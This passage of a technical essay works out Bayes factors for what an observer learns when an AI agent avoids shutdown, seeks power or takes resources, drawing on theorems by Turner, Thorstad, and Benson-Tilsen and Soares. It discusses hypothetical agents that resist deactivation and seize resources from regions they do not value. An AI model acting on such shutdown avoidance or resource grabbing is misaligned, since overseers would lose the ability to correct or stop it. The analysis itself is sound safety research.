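Swapping L1 with R1, L2 with R2, and one doorway with the other turns every option in the left room into an option in the right room. A set of options *contains a copy of* another set if some permutation φ maps every option in the second set to an option in the first. The permutation may only swap states in pairs or leave them unchanged.

Turner and colleagues state their results with an inequality, ≥most, that compares two quantities, such as the POWER of two states, across priors over reward functions. The orbit of a prior is the set of all priors obtained from it by permuting the states. "X ≥most Y" means that, in every orbit, X is larger than Y under at least as many priors as it is smaller. The results also cover individual reward functions, because a prior that puts all its probability on one reward function has an orbit that corresponds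 to the permutations of that function.

Proposition 6.6 is about states. If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then for every γ from 0 to 1

POWER_D(s, γ) ≥most POWER_D(s′, γ)

To see why, suppose that some prior D gives L1 more POWER than R1. Let φD be the same prior after the swap. Then

POWER_φD(R1) ≥ POWER_D(L1) > POWER_D(R1) ≥ POWER_φD(L1)

The first inequality holds because R1 has a copy of every option at L1, and the swap moves the rewards along with the options. The middle inequality is the supposition. The last holds because R1 before the swap has a copy of every option at L1 after the swap. So each prior that favours L1 has its own partner that favours R1, and the result follows by the same kind of counting as for Pac-Man, with a single swap.

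Proposition 6.9 is about actions, which are what an observer sees. F(s | a) denotes the options at s that begin with action a, and the proposition applies when F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′). It has two parts, and both hold for every γ from 0 to 1.

1. If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER under most priors: E[POWER_D(s_a, γ)] ≥most E[POWER_D(s_a′, γ)], where s_a is the state that follows a.
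2. If the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) at s, then a is at least as likely to be optimal under most priors: P_D(s, a, γ) ≥most P_D(s, a′, γ), where P_D is optimality probability.

The two rooms satisfy both conditions. If a reward function makes going left strictly optimal, the swap moves the rewards that made it optimal into the right room, where the robot can collect at least as much. The swap doesn't change the reward for Off, so shutting down can't become optimal instead. The second condition rules out cases in which the swap would also make a third action more rewarding.

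The right room has an option with no counterpart on the left, staying at R2, which is strictly best for some goals, so ≥most doesn't also hold in the other direction when 0 < γ < 1. For rewards drawn independently from one bounded, continuous distribution, Turner and colleagues also prove that going right is strictly more likely than going left to be optimal at every such γ. Going left therefore always gives a larger Bayes factor for a goal that requires going left, against a generic goal, than going right gives for a goal that requires going right.

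Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply to shutdown in this environment. A copy of shutdown would have to be a place that the robot can reach in one step and never leave, and the doorways don't qualify. The result about shutdown comes from a different theorem, which concerns only where the robot ends up.

### Where a patient robot ends up

As γ approaches 1, the time spent in a doorway stops mattering, and only the long-run average reward counts. Turner and colleagues describe the long run with recurrent state distributions, which give the fraction of time an agent spends in each state:

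RSD(s) = the limits of (1 − γ) f(γ) as γ → 1, one for each policy

From its starting state, the robot has six possible long-run behaviors. It can remain at L1, R1, R2 or Off, alternate between L1 and L2, or alternate between R1 and R2.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run options, D₁ and D₂. If D₁ contains a copy of D₂, and no other non-dominated long-run option shares a state with either set, then

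P_D(D₁, average) ≥most P_D(D₂, average)

where P_D(·, average) is the probability that a policy leading to one of the options in the set maximises average reward. The proof is another swap, and the condition about shared states ensures that the swap doesn't disturb the competing options.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single self-loop state x. If the agent can also reach another self-loop state, then

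P_D(every long-run option except x, average) ≥most P_D(x, average)

If Off is strictly the best place for the robot to end up, swapping the rewards of Off and R1 makes staying in R1 better than staying in Off. So avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the reward functions in every orbit, if ties count as avoiding it.

By the same corollary, most reward functions make it optimal not to end up at R1, or at any other single place. As Turner and colleagues note, a robot may still pass through a place where it doesn't settle. But it can't pass through Off, so if it shouldn't end up there, it shouldn't shut down at all, which rules out shutdown as its first move.

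Turner and Tadepalli later raised the lower bound from one half to three quarters, using the counting method they also applied to Pac-Man. Their Corollary D.12 shows that each additional self-loop state adds another swap. Off can swap rewards with L1, R1 or R2, so every orbit has at least three members that favour staying on for each one that favours shutdown.

Under a symmetric prior without ties, this lowers the limit on the Bayes factor for avoiding shutdown from 2 to 4/3.

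The counting method works only with whole numbers of copies. If three self-loop states are compared with two, Turner and Tadepalli's corollary guarantees a ratio of only 1. They conjecture a general result that allows fractional ratios such as 3/2, which would lower the limit on the Bayes factor from 2 to 5/3.

### What the first move reveals

The theorems give bounds, but for a particular prior an observer can calculate the actual probabilities. The calculation below is original to this report. It assumes that the robot maximises long-run average reward and that each state's reward is again drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

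Let a be the reward at L1 and b the reward at L2. The best long-run average on the left is the larger of a and (a + b)/2. This is at most t when a ≤ t and a + b ≤ 2t. The area of the unit square that satisfies both conditions is

G(t) = 3t²/2 for t ≤ 1/2
G(t) = 2t − 1/2 − t²/2 for t ≥ 1/2

On the right, the best average is the larger of two uniform draws, which is at most t with probability t². Shutdown is optimal when Off's reward, t, beats both rooms:

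Pr(shut down) = ∫₀¹ t² G(t) dt
= ∫₀^½ (3/2)t⁴ dt + ∫_½^1 (2t³ − t²/2 − t⁴/2) dt
= 3/320 + 217/960
= 113/480

R1, R2 and Off are each a single state that loops back to itself, with rewards drawn from the same distribution, so all three are equally likely to be the best place to stay. The robot therefore goes right with probability 226/480, twice its 113/480 probability of shutting down, and goes left with the remaining 141/480.

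| Observation | Prior probability | Largest possible factor | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids shutdown | 367/480 (76.5%) | 1.31 | 0.39 |
| Goes right | 226/480 (47.1%) | 2.12 | 1.09 |
| Goes left | 141/480 (29.4%) | 3.40 | 1.77 |
| Shuts down | 113/480 (23.5%) | 4.25 | 2.09 |

If L2 didn't exist, each of the four self-loop states would be best with probability 1/4. The option of alternating with L2 makes the left room a little more likely to be best, so the probability that avoiding shutdown is best is slightly above the guaranteed 75%.

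The rewards need not be uniform. Under any distribution, the best average on the left is at least a and at most the larger of a and b. If the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the probability of shutdown is therefore between 1/5 and 1/4, and the largest possible Bayes factor for avoiding it is between 1.25 and 1.33.

Avoiding shutdown is also poor evidence that the robot dislikes being off. The observer's estimate of Off's reward starts at 0.50 and falls only to 0.40 when she sees the robot stay on. If the robot shuts itself down, the estimate rises to 0.82.

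"Avoids shutdown" and "goes right" can describe the same movement, but they provide different amounts of evidence about the robot's goals. Suppose the observer starts with a 23.5% probability that R1 is the robot's favourite place to remain. If she learns only that the robot stayed on, the probability rises to 30.8%. It rises to 50% if she learns that the robot went right, and to 100% if she learns that it settled at R1. If a report includes only the fact that the system resisted shutdown, it leaves out most of this information, so she should ask what the system did instead.

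A larger right room makes power-seeking even less informative. Suppose the room has k places where the robot can stay, all reachable from the doorway. Replacing t² with t^k in the same integral gives the probability of shutdown, and the robot is k times as likely to go right as to shut down.

| Places to stay in the right room | Factor for avoiding shutdown | Factor for going right | Factor for going left | Factor for shutting down |
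|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 2.12 | 3.40 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.21 | 11.1 | 12.1 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 101 | 102 |

With 100 places in the right room, seeing the robot go right hardly changes the probability that any particular one is its favourite. These figures also depend on shutdown being a single state. Adding distinguishable ways of being off would make shutdown more probable, just as adding places to the right room makes going right more probable.

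### Impatient robots

With a discount rate of 0, the robot compares only the rewards of the two doorways and Off. If those rewards are independent and identically distributed, each action has probability 1/3, so its Bayes factor is at most 3. Avoiding shutdown has probability 2/3, so its Bayes factor is at most 1.5.

Going right is therefore better evidence about an impatient robot's goals than about a patient one's (3 against 2.12), but the two robots' moves are evidence about different rewards. The impatient robot's move shows that it likes the right doorway and leaves the rewards inside the room as uncertain as before, while the patient robot's move provides no evidence about the doorways.

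Turner proves that optimality probabilities converge as γ approaches 0 or 1, so the calculations for these two limits are also good approximations for very impatient or very patient robots.

If the observer doesn't know the discount rate, the robot's behaviour is some evidence about that too. Going right favours a patient robot over an impatient one by a factor of (226/480)/(1/3), or 1.41, while avoiding shutdown favours it by a factor of only 1.15. Both factors are small, but going right is still stronger evidence about the robot's patience than avoiding shutdown is about any particular goal.

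### When seeking POWER is a detour

For the patient robot, the actions that seek more POWER are less informative, but this doesn't hold in general. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent at state s₁ can go north to s₂ or north-east to s₃. With uniform independent rewards and γ = 1, s₂ has a POWER of 3/4 and s₃ has 2/3. Yet going north is optimal with probability 1/3, and going north-east with probability 2/3.

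The following layout, constructed here for illustration, gives the same four numbers. At s₂ the agent can only stay or move to s₃. At s₃ it can only stay or move to s₄, where it must remain.

From s₂ the agent can end up in any of three places, so its POWER is the average of the largest of three uniform draws, 3/4. From s₃ it can end up in only two. But going north is worthwhile only if s₂ is the best place to stay, because an agent that prefers s₃ or s₄ can get there sooner by going north-east. The extra step doesn't change the long-run average reward, so the agent prefers the shorter route only because γ is close to 1 but still below it, which makes delays matter slightly.

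Turner and colleagues explain the mismatch as a difference between mean and median. POWER is an average, so large gains for agents that strongly prefer s₂ outweigh small losses for all other agents. Optimality probability measures how often an action is best, regardless of the size of the gain.

An observer learns much more from power-seeking here. Going north has a Bayes factor of at most 3, compared with at most 1.5 for going north-east. In the layout above, going north even shows that the agent values the more powerful state for its own sake, because the probability that s₂ is its favourite rises from 1/3 to 1. The first move in the two-room environment could never support that conclusion, because the robot has to enter a room to reach anything inside it.

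Such detours are possible only if the two routes share destinations. Turner and colleagues show that when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run options, and one set contains a copy of the other, POWER and optimality agree for most goals if reward is averaged over the long run. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. An observer should therefore check whether an AI system could have reached its likely goals without gaining options before treating that gain as uninformative.

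### Options the agent doesn't know about

POWER assumes that the agent can find an optimal policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues relax this assumption with an environment that has 10^(10^10) actions. At the first state, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half lead to a final state s₁ and half to s₂. On the right, one action leads to s₃, one leads to s₄, and all the others lead to s₅.

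An agent that explores at random will soon discover s₁, s₂ and s₅ but is extremely unlikely to find s₃ or s₄. The right has more POWER by the original definition. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version based on the best policies the agent knows about, and by that measure the left has more.

The agent's knowledge also changes the observer's Bayes factors. With independent, identically distributed continuous rewards, an agent that knows all five final states goes right with probability 3/5, so the largest possible Bayes factor for going right is 1.67. An agent that knows only three goes right with probability 1/3, which raises the largest possible factor to 3. An observer who knows all five states and wrongly assumes the agent does too would therefore underestimate how much going right can reveal about its goals.

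### Shutdown and resources

Turner and colleagues prove their shutdown result for agents that maximise average reward in a finite, fully observable environment, where shutdown is a terminal state and the agent can reach other self-loop states instead. They conclude that such agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them, if physically possible. The proof covers the preference for staying on, but whether an agent can act on that preference depends on the actions available in its environment.

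The paper only conjectures that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". The two-room environment contains no resources or other agents, and the paper doesn't yet have a formal account of when seeking POWER would disempower anyone else. An observer therefore can't apply the factor of 1.31 to an AI system that acquires money or computing power. To calculate a factor for that system, she would need an environment that represents those resources and a prior over what the system might use them for.

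Reward functions also may not describe the goals of trained systems. In a May 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about this line of research, Turner called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. The Bayes factors in this section compare goals that an optimal agent actually pursues. If a trained system's goal differs from its training reward, the observer can't use that reward as a stand-in for the goal.

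## The same robot with many idle states in place of shutdown

In the two-room environment, avoiding shutdown is weak evidence about the robot's goal partly because Off is a single state. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) replaces Off with Dreamland, a network of states that the robot can enter but never leave. Inside, it can stay in any state or move to any other in one step. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

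The same reasoning that led most robots to resist shutdown now leads most of them to enter Dreamland. Three idle states are enough to contain a copy of the right room, with one standing in for the doorway and the other two for R1 and R2. The same three also contain a copy of the left room. So by Proposition 6.9 of Turner and colleagues, entering Dreamland ranks at least as high as going right under most permutations of any prior, and the same holds for going left. With four idle states, enough to stand in for L1, L2, R1 and R2, Theorem 6.13 favours Dreamland over both rooms combined if the robot is patient.

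### How the Bayes factor grows

If we drop L2, three self-loop states lie outside Dreamland (L1, R1 and R2) and k lie inside. We assume that the robot maximises long-run average reward, and that the observer treats the rewards of all 3 + k states as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the robot stays out of Dreamland with probability 3/(3 + k). The largest possible Bayes factor for staying out is the reciprocal, 1 + k/3.

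| Idle states (k) | Probability of staying out | Largest possible factor for staying out | Largest possible factor for entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 1.33 | 4 |
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 30% | 3.33 | 1.43 |
| 97 | 3% | 33.3 | 1.03 |

The first row is the old shutdown problem. By the last row, a robot that refuses to go idle provides what Kass and Raftery would call strong evidence, although nothing outside Dreamland has changed. (Leaving out L2 makes little difference. With uniform rewards and k = 7, putting it back lowers 3.33 to 3.26.)

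These figures assume that the robot may value some idle states more than others. If the observer is sure that it values them all equally, Dreamland has only one value, however many states it contains. The robot compares that value with three others, so the probability of staying out returns to 75% and the factor to 1.33.

She can also correlate the values outside Dreamland. Perhaps the robot cares only about being at work, and any of the three places will do. For k = 7, the possibilities are:

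| What the observer believes about the robot's values | Probability of staying out | Largest possible factor for staying out |
|---|---|---|
| All ten states have independent values | 30% | 3.33 |
| The idle states share one value | 75% | 1.33 |
| The three outside states share one value | 12.5% | 8 |
| Each group shares one value | 50% | 2 |

The environment and the robot's action are the same in every row. The Bayes factor varies sixfold because the observer's beliefs about which states the robot would distinguish vary across rows.

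An observer who isn't sure can average. Suppose she gives probability w to the hypothesis that the robot lumps the idle states together, and otherwise treats all the values as independent. Then

q = (3/4)w + (1 − w) × 3/(3 + k)

With w at one half and seven idle states, q is 0.525 and the largest possible factor is 1.90. Making Dreamland bigger can't raise the factor above 2.67, because q never falls below 0.375. A refusal also favours the hypothesis that the robot lumps idle states together. With k idle states, it does so by a factor of (3 + k)/4, which is 2.5 for seven idle states and 25 for 97. When Dreamland is very large, she mainly learns from a refusal that the robot sees idling as a single option, and she still can't tell what it would rather be doing.

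### Thorstad's dilemma

Thorstad built Dreamland to pose a dilemma for anyone who uses the theorems to argue that AI systems are dangerous. One option is to accept that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, but then teaching agents about Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger.

The other option is to deny that replacing shutdown with many idle states would change a sophisticated agent's behavior, because the agent would notice that the idle states are all much the same and value them accordingly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he thinks it gives up the counting argument. If replacing one shutdown state with a thousand idle ones wouldn't change what the agent does, then the fact that shutdown is a single state is little evidence of whether the agent will avoid it.

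The two options correspond to the first two rows of the last table. The second seems to give up less than Thorstad suggests, because an observer who takes it can still count the things the robot is likely to value differently. She finds three outside and one inside, which gives 75%, but the theorem no longer supports that number. The transition probabilities don't show that R1 and R2 should be separate entries while two ways of counting sheep should not, so she has to rely on her own judgement, which could be wrong.

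### Permuting the prior

The theorems can favour Dreamland even though this observer gives it only a 25% chance. They hold for every prior, including hers, but when a prior isn't symmetric, they compare how many of its *permuted versions* favour each action. They don't limit the probability under the version she holds.

If her prior gives seven idle states one shared value and three outside states independent values, permuting it changes which seven of the ten states share a value. There are 120 ways to choose the seven. Entering Dreamland is more likely to be optimal than staying out in 98 of the 120 versions. Staying out is more likely to be optimal in the other 22, including hers. Most of the 98 are beliefs nobody would hold, such as that R1, R2 and five ways of counting sheep are all worth the same to the robot while the other two ways each have an independent value.

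Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they have "endowed each orbit with the counting measure", although designers may favour some members of an orbit. They add in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

Knowing what the designers wanted can change the factor a great deal. If there is again a single Off state, and the observer knows that the designers wanted a robot that switches itself off after work, she might give a probability of 97% to Off being its favourite place and 1% to each of L1, R1 and R2. Swapping these four places gives four versions of her prior. Staying on is 99% likely in three of them, so the theorem holds. But in her own version staying on is only 3% likely, so the largest possible factor is 33 instead of 1.33.

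In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of his argument, Thorstad (2024) criticises the theorems for "designer neutrality", meaning that they assume almost nothing about the people who choose the reward function. He objects that we want to know what is likely to happen given the choices human designers will actually make. He says the theorems show at most that designers should exercise some judgement.

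### Other goals the robot might have had

Thorstad (2026) takes the objection further and calls talk of permuted goals "motivationally inert". He imagines a robot that assigns a reward of 3 to Off, 2 to each of L1 and L2, 1 to each of R1 and R2, and 0 to everything else, so it shuts itself down. If the rewards for Off and L1 had been swapped, the robot would have gone left, and under other permutations it would have gone right.

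There are 1,680 ways to distribute those eight rewards over the eight states. By a count made for this example, shutting down is strictly best for a patient robot in 321 of them, staying on is strictly best in 1,210, and the two tie in 149. Thorstad replies that the robot maximises its own values, not permutations of them. The other 1,679 reward functions matter only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of them.

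He thinks the most natural reading of the theorems relies on that. On this reading, a robot that wants to be shut down looks lucky, since most permutations of its values would have led it to resist. He uses himself as a counterexample. He can help an old lady across the street, or he can rob, blackmail or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Most permutations of these values would favour a crime, but it doesn't follow that he is lucky to be law-abiding, or that he would be luckier if the list included more crimes.

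The example is an equally good criticism of symmetric priors. An observer who gave equal weight to all 24 permutations would expect Thorstad to help with probability 1/4. If she added 96 more crimes to the list, that probability would fall to 1%, and seeing him help would favor the hypothesis that he is kind to old ladies by a factor of 100. Anyone who knew how people are brought up would already have expected him to help and would learn very little from seeing it.

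Thorstad wants to show that the theorems don't give us much reason to *expect* dangerous power-seeking. For an observer who has already seen some, his argument has an awkward consequence. If he is right that capable agents trained in reasonable environments would reliably prefer shutdown to harming people, then q for resisting shutdown in order to harm people is small. Suppose it is 2%. The largest possible factor is then 50, and an agent that does resist has given her strong evidence that something went wrong. The people with most reason to shrug at the same observation are those who find the counting argument convincing, since they expected it from nearly any goal. (How training actually changes these probabilities is an empirical question, which no count of permutations can settle.)

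The degree of power-seeking matters too. Thorstad separates the claim that many agents will pursue power from the claim that they'll pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He uses money as an example: he has plenty of uses for it and hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Drawing a salary has a q near 1 and robbing a bank has a tiny q, so an observer who counts both as "seeking money" will badly underestimate how much the robbery reveals. Before using any of the small factors for shutdown avoidance, she should check whether the agent merely kept working or disabled a guard to do so.

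### Simplicity priors

A symmetric prior is hard to defend for real agents, and Turner has argued that power-seeking can also arise under a more plausible one. A simplicity prior gives a reward function a weight of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

The argument begins with a program for a reward function that makes dying optimal. Extra code searches the permutations of the states for one that satisfies the theorem and applies it to the rewards, so the longer program computes a reward function that makes survival optimal. If the extra code adds at most c bits, the new reward function has at least 1/2^c of the original's weight.

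Now suppose that n permutations are available, that each costs at most c bits, and that their results never coincide. Leaving ties aside, survival has at least n/2^c times the weight of its opposite, so

q ≥ n/(n + 2^c), and therefore 1/q ≤ 1 + 2^c/n

With n = 3 and c = 10, the largest possible factor could be anything up to 342, compared with a limit of 1.33 under a symmetric prior. An observer with a simplicity prior therefore can't tell from this bound whether resisting shutdown is evidence barely worth mentioning or very strong evidence. Ten bits is also an optimistically small value for c, not much more than one character of text.

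The real value of c is probably far higher. Turner at first treated c as independent of the environment, but the added code needs a description of the environment to search for a suitable permutation. He accepted this correction, which means the bound gets weaker as the environment gets more complex. At c = 100, the upper limit on the factor is about 4 × 10^29, which is too high to be useful.

More permutations don't restore the tight bound, because the program also has to specify which one to use. Suppose each variant consists of the original program and a self-delimiting code that picks out a permutation. By Kraft's inequality, the values of 2^−(code length) for all such codes add up to at most 1. The weight guaranteed to survival therefore can't exceed the weight of its opposite, so the limit on the factor can't fall below 2. A million symmetries would lower the limit to 1.000001 under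 a symmetric prior, but with this construction they can do no better than a single symmetry.

Turner agrees that the bound is weak and suspects that it is loose by several orders of magnitude, because many reward functions that favour survival must have short programs that don't start from one that favours death. That is plausible, but it relies on a guess about which goals have short programs, and the answer depends on the programming language. Turner concedes that some languages might make goals without power-seeking especially simple to write.

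A program that assigns one value to every idle state in Dreamland is usually shorter than one that lists seven separate values, at least in a language that can pick out idle states concisely. An observer with a simplicity prior should therefore expect the idle states' values to be strongly correlated. If she treats the outside states as independent, her Bayes factor will be closer to 1.33 than to 3.33.

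### How many options the real world offers

Turner has a good answer to the complaint that an observer can get any result she likes by splitting states. The agent's sensors and software determine which situations it can distinguish, so the number of "game over" states in Pac-Man is a fact about the program. If engineers built a robot with thousands of distinguishable idle states, and its goals could favor any of them, it probably would go idle. On this view, Thorstad has described a different environment, and the theorem holds in both.

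This accounts for the number of states but not for how their values are correlated. A robot with a camera can distinguish millions of images of a dark cupboard, but hardly any goal a person would give it depends on which image it sees.

The largest possible Bayes factor for staying out is 1 + k/m, where m is the number of independently valued places outside and k is the number inside, so only the ratio of the two matters. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a blog post by Turner, notes that the results don't change if a sharper sensor doubles the options on both sides. A reader objected in the comments that people may model one branch in detail and the other only roughly, in which case the detailed branch will dominate. Turner agreed and described his remarks as only the start of a theory.

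The post also contains the best reason to think real environments are nothing like Dreamland. Turner writes that in the real world an agent can do "trillions and trillions" of things if it stays alive and not much otherwise. With a trillion places outside Dreamland, a million idle states inside it give a factor of only 1.000001. Engineers would need more than two trillion idle states to bring the factor back to 3.33.

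A robot that stays out of Dreamland can usually idle as well. It could do whatever it would do in Dreamland in a corner of the right room, and still be able to leave. Dreamland has more states than the rooms only because Thorstad's example doesn't let the robot idle anywhere else. If every idle state has a counterpart outside Dreamland, m is at least as large as k and the factor can't exceed 2.

Even so, the trillion places count as separate options only if the robot might value each one independently. People often build reward functions from a few features, as with the four item weights in Montezuma's Revenge. Turner acknowledges this limitation in the post. If a delivery robot's reward depends only on how many parcels arrive on time, most of the trillion places are worth the same to it.

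The 2025 paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* discusses Thorstad's criticisms and defends what it calls an "important kernel of truth" in the idea of instrumental convergence. It also grants that in many situations, no notion of power that could be a convergent goal ranks the agent's options. The choice between the rooms and Dreamland looks like one of these situations if we compare the options without permuting anything, because each leads to places that the other doesn't. In that case, the observer has to get q entirely from what she knows about the robot and its makers.

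## An agent taking resources from a region it does not care about

The theorems so far compare a goal with its permutations, so an observer can't use them without deciding how probable each permutation is. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, consider agents that don't care what happens to some part of the world, instead of permuting goals. They prove that, under certain conditions, every such agent takes resources from that part. An observer who sees an agent take resources wants to make the reverse inference, from the taking to whether the agent cares about the place they came from.

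### Regions and resources

The model divides the universe into separate regions, each with its own state. At every time step, the agent allocates some of its resources to regions, keeps the rest, and chooses an action for each region. The resources allocated to a region determine which actions are possible there. A region's next state depends only on its present state and the action taken in it, so regions affect each other only through the agent's stock of resources. That stock grows or shrinks depending on the agent's actions in each region.

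Resources can be energy, matter, machines or techniques. For example, Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent space travel by making the agent's actions useless in some regions until it has spent the resources needed to reach them.

When the agent halts, it receives a utility for the final state of each region, and its total is the sum:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

This sum is the agent's reward function. The agent knows how every region works, and it follows a strategy with the highest total. If several strategies tie, the agent's choice among them is unspecified.

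The theorems use four more terms.

- An agent is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region gives it the same utility.
- A *null action* produces no new resources, although it may change the region.
- A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that returns all the resources it borrows at every step, and produces something new at one step or more.
- A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that borrows nothing.

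### "Some optimal strategy" and "all optimal strategies"

If an agent is indifferent to a region and has an optimal strategy compatible with a cheap lunch there, then *some* optimal strategy includes a non-null action in that region (Theorem 1). Compatible means that the lunch borrows only resources the strategy isn't using in other regions. The agent can add the lunch to its plan without disturbing anything it cares about, so its utility stays the same.

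Taking the resources is one of the best things the agent can do, but an observer can't infer from this how likely the agent is to take them, because leaving them may be just as good. If the two options are tied, the probability depends on how the agent breaks ties. It is 0 if the agent does as little as possible and 1 if it hoards.

Theorem 2 removes the tie by assuming the agent has a use for the resources. Call the region h, and let u be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from h. Suppose a plan for the other regions is worth v, which is more than u, and a compatible cheap lunch in h supplies the extra resources this plan needs. If the agent is indifferent to h, then *all* optimal strategies include a non-null action there.

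1. Combine the better plan with the cheap lunch. The lunch supplies what the plan needs, so the agent can carry out both. The total utility is v plus the utility of region h, which is some constant c because the agent is indifferent to h.
2. Now take any strategy with only null actions in h. It gets no new resources from h, so everything it does in the other regions would be possible without h. Those regions are therefore worth at most u.
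3. Region h is still worth c, so the total for this strategy is at most u + c.
4. Since v is greater than u, the combined strategy is better. No strategy with only null actions in h can be optimal.

Theorem 3 extends the result to agents that care about h a little. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of h. If v is greater than u + Δ, all optimal strategies still include a non-null action in h. The proof is the same, except that the combined strategy may now leave h in its worst state. This reduces utility by at most Δ, which is less than the gain elsewhere.

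### Two agents that take the same resources

The Bayes factors from here on are original calculations.

An agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants to calculate digits of π may both be indifferent to region h. If the conditions of Theorem 2 hold for both, each takes something from h with probability 1. Observing an agent take something from h therefore gives a Bayes factor of exactly 1 between the two goals, whether or not the prior is symmetric and however either agent breaks ties.

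By Theorem 3, the Bayes factor is also 1 between an agent that is indifferent to region h and one that cares about h, but less than it stands to gain by taking the resources there. Seeing the resources disappear therefore doesn't tell us which kind of agent took them.

The theorem doesn't cover every indifferent agent, because whether v exceeds u depends on the agent's goal. An agent that already has everything it wants has no use for more resources. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to take them, and an indifferent agent with a use for them always takes them, then seeing the resources taken favours the second kind of agent over the first by a factor of 2. The observer learns something about whether the agent needs resources elsewhere, but nothing about what it would use them for.

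A single non-null action, such as picking up one fallen branch in a forest, is enough to satisfy the theorems, so they don't give the likelihood that an agent clears the whole forest.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares do calculate how far an agent goes in taking resources in one small example, the Bit Universe. Every region contains the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or back. The agent gives each region i a weight wᵢ of zero or more, and its utility is the sum over all regions of wᵢ times the number of 1s in region i.

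If the agent gives zero weight to region h and positive weight to every other region, and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as h has bits, then every optimal strategy burns all the bits in h or all but one. This is because the energy could always turn another 0 outside h into a 1.

If w_h is positive, the agent still burns bits in h, even if h is the only thing it cares about. It ends with at most one 0 in the region, because with two it could burn one and use the energy to set the other to 1.

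Burning can therefore be evidence *for* concern. Suppose every bit outside h is already an X, and h has two 0s left. An agent that cares about h is certain to burn one of them. An indifferent agent has no use for the energy. If it burns something half the time, seeing a bit burn favours concern by a factor of 2. How the agent uses the energy is better evidence than the burning.

An agent can care about h without caring what its inhabitants want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagine that people live in h, and argue that the agent probably won't satisfy their preferences, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. For instance, if the inhabitants want a pattern of 0s and 1s unrelated to the agent's preferences, an agent that sets every bit to 1 matches about half of it.

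### One bit each

The smallest interesting case has two regions, h and b, with one bit each. The bit in h is 1 and the bit in b is 0. The agent can leave both alone, for a utility of w_h, or burn the bit in h and use the energy to set the bit in b to 1, for a utility of w_b. So it burns the bit in h whenever w_h is below w_b. Theorem 3 gives the same condition, with Δ = w_h, u = 0 and v = w_b.

The observer compares an agent that is indifferent to h with one that cares about it. For the caring agent, she treats w_h as equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She treats w_b the same way for both agents, independently of w_h. The indifferent agent always burns the bit, while the caring agent burns it half the time, so burning favours indifference by a factor of 2. If the observer initially gave indifference a 20% probability, she now gives it 33%.

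Burning also lowers the value of w_h she expects in an agent that does care, from 1/2 to 1/3, because w_h must then be the smaller of two uniform draws.

A factor of 2 isn't worth more than a bare mention on Kass and Raftery's scale, and the factor shrinks as the energy becomes more useful. In the table, w_h still ranges from 0 to 1, but the range of w_b varies. The last two columns apply to agents that care about h.

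| Range of w_b | Probability that a caring agent burns the bit | Factor for indifference if the bit burns | Expected w_h if the bit burns | Expected w_h if the agent spares it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 5% | 20 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0 to 10 | 95% | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 0 to 100 | 99.5% | 1.005 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The more useful a resource is, the less evidence taking it provides that the agent is indifferent to its source. When w_b can be as high as 10, nearly every agent burns the bit, so the observer's probability that the agent is indifferent to the bit rises only from 20% to 20.8%. If the energy is of very little use, an agent that burns the bit anyway probably places almost no value on the bit.

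A resource can also be valuable because it has many uses. Suppose the agent could spend a resource from h on any one of k projects elsewhere, and the values of the projects and of leaving h alone are independent draws from 0 to 1. The factor for indifference is then 1 + 1/k, which is also the largest possible factor for a Pac-Man who survives to choose among k fruits. By this measure, taking money or energy reveals the least. But few resources are useful for everything. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* grants that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to assume that generic resources help an agent achieve any end at all.

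Repeated taking can strengthen the evidence that an agent is indifferent to h. Suppose the same agent goes through ten separate one-bit universes, each with a new region b whose weight, w_b, is drawn independently from 0 to 1. If the agent burns the bit in h every time, the Bayes factor for indifference rises from 2 after the first burn to 11 after the tenth. If b has the same weight every time, the last nine burns add no evidence and the factor stays at 2. Each burn shows only that the agent's weight on h, w_h, is below that universe's w_b, so the most informative burn is the one with the lowest w_b, which is also the one that gained the agent least.

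### Other fuel

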